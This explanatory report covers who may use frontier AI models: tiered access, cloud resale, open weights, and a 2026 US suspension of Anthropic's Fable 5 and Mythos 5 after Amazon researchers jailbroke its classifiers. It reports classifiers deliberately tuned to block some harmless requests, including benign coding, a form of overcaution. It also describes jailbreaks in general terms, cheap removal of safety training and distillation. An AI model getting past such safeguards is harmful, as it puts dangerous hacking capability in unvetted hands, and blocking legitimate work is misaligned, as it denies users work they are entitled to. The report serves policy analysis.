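# Who may use advanced AI models: access rules, enforcement and suspension

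## What it means to have access to an advanced model

An advanced model, often called a frontier model, is an AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. A handful of companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and most users never have a copy. They send text over the internet to the company that serves the model (the provider), and its servers send back an answer. The provider controls those servers, so it can refuse any request. For years each company set the grounds for refusal in its own terms of service, but in 2026 governments began to set them too.

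The change came with models that are very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A hospital's security team can use such a model to find and close the holes in its own network, but a criminal can use it to find the same holes and break in. Specialists call this dual use, meaning that the same request does good or harm depending on who makes it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites an early case from late 2025. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets, using a model that anyone could buy access to. By the end of June 2026, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic was describing its Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The company had by then reserved its strongest hacking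 capabilities for vetted defenders, under a programme named Project Glasswing. That same month, a US government order led it to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version on general sale, for every user, and Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July.

### From the weights to the user

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without asking the developer, the company that trained it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it, with its user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. The same weights can be used in many systems, and the risks differ between them.

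A person's question reaches a model's weights through the person's account, the route the request travels, and the servers that run the model. A different party may control each.

Developers often rent their servers. In May 2026 Anthropic leased Colossus 1, a data centre with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, whose chief executive Elon Musk also runs a competing AI business. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported Musk's claim that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. It is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Losing a leased data centre this way would probably reduce a large developer's service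 rather than end it, since large developers seldom depend on a single data centre.

The request itself can travel by an app such as ChatGPT, by a programming interface (API) through which a customer's own software calls the model, or by a cloud company that resells the model. With its own app or API, the developer is also the provider and can turn off a model or a customer directly. Reselling complicates this, and the details matter. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Anthropic's Claude models in two ways:

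- On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs everything. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS owns, and that the developer cannot enter those accounts or read customers' prompts and answers.
- On the similarly named Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, while AWS handles login and billing, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* sets out.

So a developer that wants to stop one Bedrock customer presumably has to ask AWS to do it, and has to rely on AWS to notice the misuse. Contracts partly address this. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers let AWS offer their models only on the condition that AWS staff carry out human review. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also reserves the right to suspend a customer from any model, or from all of Bedrock, for breaking the rules or failing to answer questions about its use.

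Finally, access depends on the user's account, which the customer's own administrators partly control. On Bedrock, AWS requires someone with purchasing permissions to enable certain models once before colleagues can use them. Employers can also restrict which models their staff use. Microsoft, whose own cloud resells Anthropic's Fable 5, reportedly restricted its staff's use of the model because of a new rule on retaining customer data, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*.

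A government usually cannot cut off access itself at any point in this chain. It has to instruct or persuade a company that can, and how much access is cut off depends on which company it chooses. An order to the developer can close every route to the model, while an order to one reseller leaves the other routes open.

### Four kinds of access

Ordinary use means use with the safeguards on. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse. Others are separate from the model, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. A flagged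 request went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and conceded that it had tuned the classifiers so that they also caught some harmless requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It does not change the weights, as Hurel and colleagues point out, and its effect ends with the session.

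Some users get the same model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity blocks, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to its Glasswing partners. Finding flaws in code is a dual-use skill, meaning that it can be used for both defence and attack, and a classifier cannot tell from a request whether the code belongs to the person asking. The developer therefore checks the person instead and then removes the filter. This is called tiered access, and an organisation that passes the check is called a trusted partner. Different tiers can lift different safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cybersecurity ones. It had found that its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy, which uses harmless viruses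 as carriers, but it is a concern if the user wants a harmful one.

Testing access serves a different purpose: the holder wants to learn what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. Before Fable 5's release the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attacked its safeguards, for thousands of hours in total if one counts the company's own teams, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). How deep a tester may look varies a great deal. Hurel and colleagues use three levels:

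| Level | What the tester gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the tester's prompts, and basic documentation |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each word fragment, and often the ability to train it further on new examples |
| White-box | The weights, internal activity, training data and design documents |

Each further level of access allows better testing but exposes more that a thief would want. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promises evaluators "sufficient" access, but Hurel and colleagues found no agreement on what counts as sufficient.

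The fourth kind of access is possession of the weights. Some developers grant it deliberately by publishing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. People can also get the weights through a leak. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, with too little protection on the files. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where people Meta had not approved could download it.

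Possession differs from the other three because it needs no further cooperation from the provider. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can withdraw access by refusing requests. A downloaded model runs on its holder's machine even if the developer later wants to withdraw it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warned that unsafe models could spread around the world with "no way to retract them", and that the developer and the authorities would lose track of who was using the model and for what. The holder can also change the weights, and unlike a jailbreak, that change lasts. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a criminal tool from 2023 whose maker claimed to have taken an open model, GPT-J, and trained it further on data about malicious software.

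The distinction between possessing a model and using it through a hosted service is less clear in practice than in principle. A tester who receives the weights on its own computers possesses them, whatever the agreement calls the arrangement. A cloud reseller also possesses them, so the developer depends on a contract and on a known company's willingness to honour it. That is still far more protection than the developer has against an anonymous downloader. A rival can also copy some of a hosted model's ability without obtaining the weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. Users who lose access also keep what they have already learned from a model, such as a flaw in a bank's software.

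### Requests, directives and what follows from them

Five words recur in disputes about access. Two of them describe what a government does, and the other three describe what happens to users.

A company may lawfully refuse a request. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A directive is a binding instruction to a named provider. The Commerce Department issued one to Anthropic on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

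A restriction limits who may use a model, or for what, while the model stays in service. OpenAI responded to the White House with a restriction, offering a preview to selected partners only. A suspension temporarily withdraws access already granted, for everyone or for one class of users. Anthropic suspended both its models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A permanent withdrawal has no planned return and usually happens for commercial reasons. xAI, Musk's AI company, apparently dropped Grok 4.1 Fast, a model that a project named SpeechMap had chosen only in March. The programmer Simon Willison relays the complaint of a customer who vowed never to depend on an xAI product again.

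The legal form of an instruction is a poor guide to its effect. The directive to Anthropic named foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Accounts differ on how much control the request to OpenAI gave the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that the government could veto partners or that it was merely notified of them. The company said that such a process should not become the long-term default, but it complied, two weeks after the directive had shown what could follow a voluntary arrangement. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended in early July, after the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

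### Five questions for any access framework

Kembery and colleagues define model access governance as deciding which groups should have what style of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. This definition works well for granting access but gives little detail about removing it. A framework has to answer five questions to work in a dispute.

1. Which models does it cover? The line may follow a measured capability or somebody's judgement, and similar names can hide the difference. AWS (2026) lists Fable 5.1, which followed Fable 5 in September, as a "Covered Model", a category that Anthropic defines and applies itself. A "covered frontier model" under US Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, is one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government keeps classified.
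2. Who is eligible? The answer may turn on profession, employer, nationality or a record of past use, and each calls for different proof.
3. On what conditions? Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on resellers' platforms as well as its own. That was the rule that reportedly troubled Microsoft.
4. How does anyone enforce the conditions? Classifiers, logs and identity checks all help, but only for the party that operates them. AWS keeps the retained Bedrock traffic and does not share it with the developer.
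5. How does access stop, and how does it come back? Somebody has to decide, on some standard of evidence, and users need to know how much warning they will get and in what order they will return. RUSI asks what recourse there is for those on the wrong side of the line. Kembery and colleagues wanted companies to publish their criteria for rolling access back, and governments to consider how to help people who lose it.

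Anthropic answered the first four questions in some detail when it announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On the fifth, it gave a timetable for removing Fable 5 from subscription plans while server capacity was short, but did not mention withdrawal for safety or legal reasons. The Commerce Department's directive arrived three days later.

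## How the United States suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had threatened Anthropic with export controls over access to an older Mythos model before the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traced how the older model's list of users grew. Anthropic began in April with twelve American partners, added some 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies, and then gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas. The administration approved that list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. According to The Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some press reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House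 threatened export controls over the telecoms company's access, and Anthropic cut the company off. A source close to Anthropic said the threat had been unnecessary.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was fighting that decision in court.

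### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's classifiers would have Mythos 5's abilities without going through Anthropic's vetting. Uren (2026) notes in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that the release plan made sense only if the safeguards worked.

Anthropic did not expect its classifiers to work perfectly. They also blocked some harmless requests, which served as a safety margin, and the company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only within this margin, so the user gets an answer that should have been blocked but does little damage. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak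 of Fable 5 by 30 June. Much of the June dispute was about the severity of a jailbreak that Amazon had found.

### From Amazon's report to the Commerce letter

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a reseller of its models, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the launch. Anthropic later said they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan.

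On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers, were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear what they reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that all six companies found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

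On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same things. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and by about 10 pm Anthropic had taken both models offline while keeping its other models available.

Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement rather than ordering a shutdown. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting the models to any destination worldwide or making them available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered deemed exports, meaning releases to foreigners inside the United States, so it also applied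 to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. Rozenshtein read the rules as exempting employees with permanent US residence, which would make the order slightly narrower than Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" suggests. The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners quickly enough to comply.

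Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. News Times, carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reported that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The accounts are probably compatible, because the export rules Lutnick cited concern military intelligence and the letter therefore had to mention it. Neither outlet reported any facts in the letter about a jailbreak, and Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics.

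The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity blocks to bypass and was available only to selected partners. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls with the company. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. But concern about who was on Anthropic's list of selected partners would explain the inclusion of Mythos 5 better than concern about Fable 5's classifiers. Officials may also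 simply have treated the two as one technology, since they share the same underlying model.

### Whether Anthropic refused

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, published the administration's account on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had come forward with a jailbreak of the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and he refused. The government then issued the export control "reluctantly", and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos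 as a cyberweapon. On this view, a bypass that lets people use such a weapon is serious almost by definition. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

Unnamed sources supported this account. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing. Another said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the fault or pause access. But Sacks's post is weaker evidence than it looks, because he presented it as a belief formed in conversations with people inside and outside government and did not claim to have taken part in the calls with Anthropic.

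Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. In its statement of 12 June, it added that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It called the order a misunderstanding. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ordinarily ask.

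In its first statement, Anthropic said that the technique had identified vulnerabilities, but not that the model had also written code to exploit one. The company disclosed this in its account of 30 June, along with test results showing that weaker models could write the same code. Anthropic may well be right that the flaw was minor, but the omission matters because exploit code is closer to an attack than a list of vulnerabilities is.

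The two sides disagree about several other events:

| Event | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| The launch on 9 June | It had tried to get Anthropic to delay, according to an official whom Uren cites | The government explicitly approved the release |
| Friday's first contact | Officials spoke with the company for hours early in the day, trying to get it to pull the model | The government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without details |
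| Reaching Amodei | The company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and unreachable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| The request to act | Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 | It never refused to fix anything |

On the last point, the two sides may be describing the same conversations. Nobody disputes that the government wanted Fable 5 fixed or withdrawn, or that it was still running when the letter arrived. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily. But a company can decline to withdraw a product immediately and still be willing to fix it. If the deadline was 90 minutes, withdrawal was probably the only way to meet it, because training and testing a new safeguard takes longer than that. So there is fairly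 good evidence that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model, but much less evidence that it refused to fix it.

The Irish Times reported that the administration had been able to use Mythos for several weeks before the launch and did not stop the launch. This does not show that the administration approved of it.

The firmest evidence is the text of Lutnick's letters, which several news organisations saw, and officials' later statements on the record. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified to a House committee. Kessler said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model's spread and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called. Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing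 centre. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

That testimony does not establish what the evaluation found or whether anyone had finished it before the letter went out. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, had already asked when officials first told Anthropic of their concerns, whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the fault, and what would persuade the department to lift the order (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

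### Mythos 5 returns to a list of organisations

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined them. By Tuesday the two sides were at an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan, though talks continued.

Personalities seem to have mattered. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said that this reduced the friction. Lutnick addressed the first letter to Amodei and the next one to Brown.

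In that letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The partners, listed in an annex, included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to these partners, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Under the first letter, access had depended on a person's nationality, but access to Mythos 5 now depended mainly on their employer, which Anthropic could check far more easily.

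Everyone else remained under the order, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards. This order is understandable because the government could name every organisation that would get Mythos 5, while anyone with a subscription could use Fable 5. The exemption covered only American institutions, so it excluded the foreign partners among the roughly 200 firms that had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June.

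It was unclear at the time what Anthropic had done to earn even this much. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and recorded the company's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

### Conditions and promises

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, and the cloud resellers were to follow as quickly as possible.

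Reuters journalists saw the letter. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to three things:

- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to inform the government of any malicious activity.

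Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". The three undertakings are therefore conditions at least for keeping the controls off. They are loosely worded, and the reported text contains no deadlines or measures for judging whether Anthropic has broken them.

The most concrete change was a new classifier, which the reported text does not mention. Anthropic worked closely with the government to train it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, a more precise figure than Anthropic's own. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, sending those requests to the weaker model. Government researchers at CAISI tested both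 the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the order. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

In practice, the government probably required the classifier before it would lift the controls. It had demanded a fix from the beginning, and Sacks had said that a patch would end the matter. Lutnick's public announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, based the withdrawal of the controls on the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that something had changed. Still, no published document says that the controls would have stayed in place without the classifier.

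Anthropic announced four further commitments on 30 June. It would give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the evaluators. It would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it built in response, and send its threat reports to the government before publishing them. It would provide dedicated teams and a share of its computing capacity for joint research. It would also work towards a security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers, which it described as voluntary. Some of these commitments extended nearly two years of work with government testers.

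Set against Lutnick's letter, as Thomas and colleagues reported it, the changes and promises divide roughly as follows:

| Change or promise | In the letter of 30 June? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Not by name, though it fits the duty to address security risks | Probably a condition in practice |
| Reporting malicious activity | Yes | Condition |
| Protocols for current and future models | Yes | Condition |
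| Early government access | Not by name, though the protocols could include it | Voluntary on paper |
| Sharing jailbreaks, new safeguards and threat reports | Only as far as they concern malicious activity | Partly a condition |
| Joint research | No | Voluntary |
| Common industry standard | No | Voluntary |

A voluntary promise may still have been part of the deal to restore the models. According to Herrera and Nolan, Politico reported on 18 June that a deal would include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic presented such a framework as a project with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

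Outsiders could not easily check which promises the government had required. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, describes a settlement that the department and the company negotiated "outside of public view". According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said in September that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked", but he did not list the administration's requests.

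The legal position did little to settle who could use Mythos 5. From 30 June Anthropic needed no licence to offer the model to anyone, in the United States or abroad. But the company said that day that it was still coordinating with the government before extending access to the rest of its Glasswing partners.

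## The case for letting developers decide who gets access

After the June order was withdrawn, Anthropic was again free under US law to choose who could use Mythos 5. The strongest reason to leave that choice with a developer is that the developer can tailor access to each user. The order had to apply to a class of people, in this case foreigners, while a developer can approve a single team inside a company and change what that team gets.

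In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that the greatest risk comes from letting users prompt the model directly, because malicious users can try to steer it towards harm. Someone who receives only a finished patch can do much less damage. In August the company therefore connected Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and lists its flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but cannot ask it to write an attack, a safeguard that works only if the code they scan is their own.

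Tailoring access this closely takes detailed knowledge of the model, and the developer knows the most about it. Its staff test the model first, build the safeguards and see what users ask for once the model is on sale. Their knowledge has limits, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. But a regulator would know less at first and would probably depend on the developer for much of its information.

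Developers can also act fast. Anthropic took two models offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. It can change its access rules far faster than a legislature could by statute. Until October, its scheme for security professionals had one level of access and excluded the Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the scheme now has three levels and includes Mythos, and the company aims to decide applications for the lowest level within two days.

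### From staged release to published policies

Developers have restricted access since at least 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, and held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months, while it watched for misuse. This approach, called staged release, gives the developer more time, but everyone eventually gets the model. OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so it could not have withdrawn any version.

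The researcher Toby Shevlane proposed a more lasting form of control, called structured access. Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that under this approach users reach the model only through an interface the developer controls, which lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Keeping the weights private matters because safety training is cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed it from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

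Structured access lets a developer choose its users, but it doesn't supply rules for choosing them. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) complained that companies' access decisions were often ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework at the time, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define a trusted party. Kembery and Reed wanted each company to publish a Responsible Access Policy.

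Under such a policy, a company would first test what its model can do under each type of access, because a model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous once users can train it further. It would then assess each group of users by their goals, skill, time and resources. It would put the results in a grid, with governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public down the side, and chat, API, further training and downloadable weights across the top. Each cell would record whether the evidence shows that this access is safe and beneficial, suggests that the risks outweigh the benefits, or is insufficient to decide.

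The company would also commit in advance to granting no new style of access without a safety case, a reasoned argument that the access is safe. It would state beforehand how strong the test evidence had to be, who was accountable for the decision, and what would lead it to grant or withdraw access. Kembery and Reed called for the most caution over downloadable weights.

The proposal leaves the decision with the developer but limits its freedom to improvise. Kembery and Reed worried that a company might loosen access to gain more paying customers. They also worried that a policy that looked good but changed little could weaken support for legislation without making anyone safer.

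### The programmes now running

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

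Anthropic chose these partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to use a short head start, but the method does not scale. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, and it expected rival developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

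For everyone else, Anthropic has the Cyber Verification Program, which security professionals can apply to join. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and the networks that carry payments between banks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that by November security teams were applying for the newest Mythos model through this programme, and life scientists through a parallel one.

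OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company now calls it Daybreak and divides it into Blue, for defensive work, and Red, for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reported in September that thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI announced $1 billion to pay for subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

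The three programmes answer the five questions for an access framework as follows:

| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 200 organisations (June) | No published figure | About 2,000 organisations and workspaces (September) |
| Which models? | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onwards | Blue: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models. Red: also GPT-6.2 Astra and specialised cyber models |
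| Who is eligible? | Organisations that Anthropic selects, mostly providers of critical infrastructure and software | Individuals for Defense Access; organisations for all tiers | Adults for Blue; organisations for both tiers |
| On what conditions? | Security requirements, which the June announcement does not list | Internal use only, unless Anthropic approves a product or service; data retention, with some exemptions | Only systems that the user owns or has permission to test; no resale |
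| How does the company enforce them? | Monitoring of retained traffic | Identity checks, limits on the number of users, human review of flagged traffic | Identity checks, hardware security keys for individuals, remaining safeguards |
| How does access stop and return? | No published procedure | Anthropic can withdraw it for policy violations; refused applicants can reapply after seven days | Individuals lose it if their account security lapses; they can reapply, with no guarantee |

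Anthropic lets even its lowest tier use Mythos 5.2 and varies the safeguards by tier, while OpenAI mainly varies the model. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things, in all tiers. At OpenAI, a Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but the same treatment as any other customer when using the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Even organisations in the Red tier need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted model. OpenAI's approach is more cautious with new models, but a defender who qualifies only for Blue has to choose between the best model and the one that refuses least.

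Some enforcement is strict and automatic. If an organisation on Anthropic's API exceeds its limit of 75 people for Red Team Access, or 25 for Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI leaves the reduced safeguards off by default, so even an approved user has to turn them on.

### Two designs on paper

Toh and Jain's three-tier model sorts AI systems by what people need them for. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download or use anonymously. Tier 2, for exploration, serves researchers and businesses, who face more checks as the models become more capable. Tier 3 contains models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations may use, with full logging and no public weights.

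A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its declared purpose together with evidence of its safety. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest applies. A company therefore could not lower a powerful model's tier by selling it as a teaching aid. A less capable model would also move towards Tier 3 if it ran for long periods with authority to act outside its own system.

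Applied literally, this scheme would seem to take the best models away from ordinary subscribers, since Fable 5.2 is a frontier model even with its safeguards on. Anthropic vets only people who want safeguards removed, which serves far more people as long as the safeguards work. Toh and Jain would also take the decision about access away from developers. They accept that developers can assign tiers quickly, but want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify the result.

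The matrix that Hurel and colleagues developed at RUSI covers a narrower group: outside evaluators who test closed models. It has eight types of access and rates how far each one contributes to theft, tampering and other security risks. A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means that the access contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix, with its terms simplified, looks like this:

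| What the evaluator may do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Jailbreak | Access that continues after permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Read the weights and internal activity | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Change the weights or safety controls | Medium | High | High | High |
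| Use the servers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change the model carries the most risk, but that every type of access carries some. Even an evaluator who can only ask questions is well placed to find a jailbreak. Based on its risk ratings, the paper recommends handling jailbreaks with an agreed way to report them and a time limit on testing. It also recommends credentials that expire automatically, so that access doesn't continue too long.

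The ratings are meant to be indicative and are based on published research, reported incidents and workshops with experts. Google supported the project. A developer can use the matrix to decide how to protect a given kind of access, but the matrix does not rate evaluators, so the developer still has to judge whom to trust.

### Three applications

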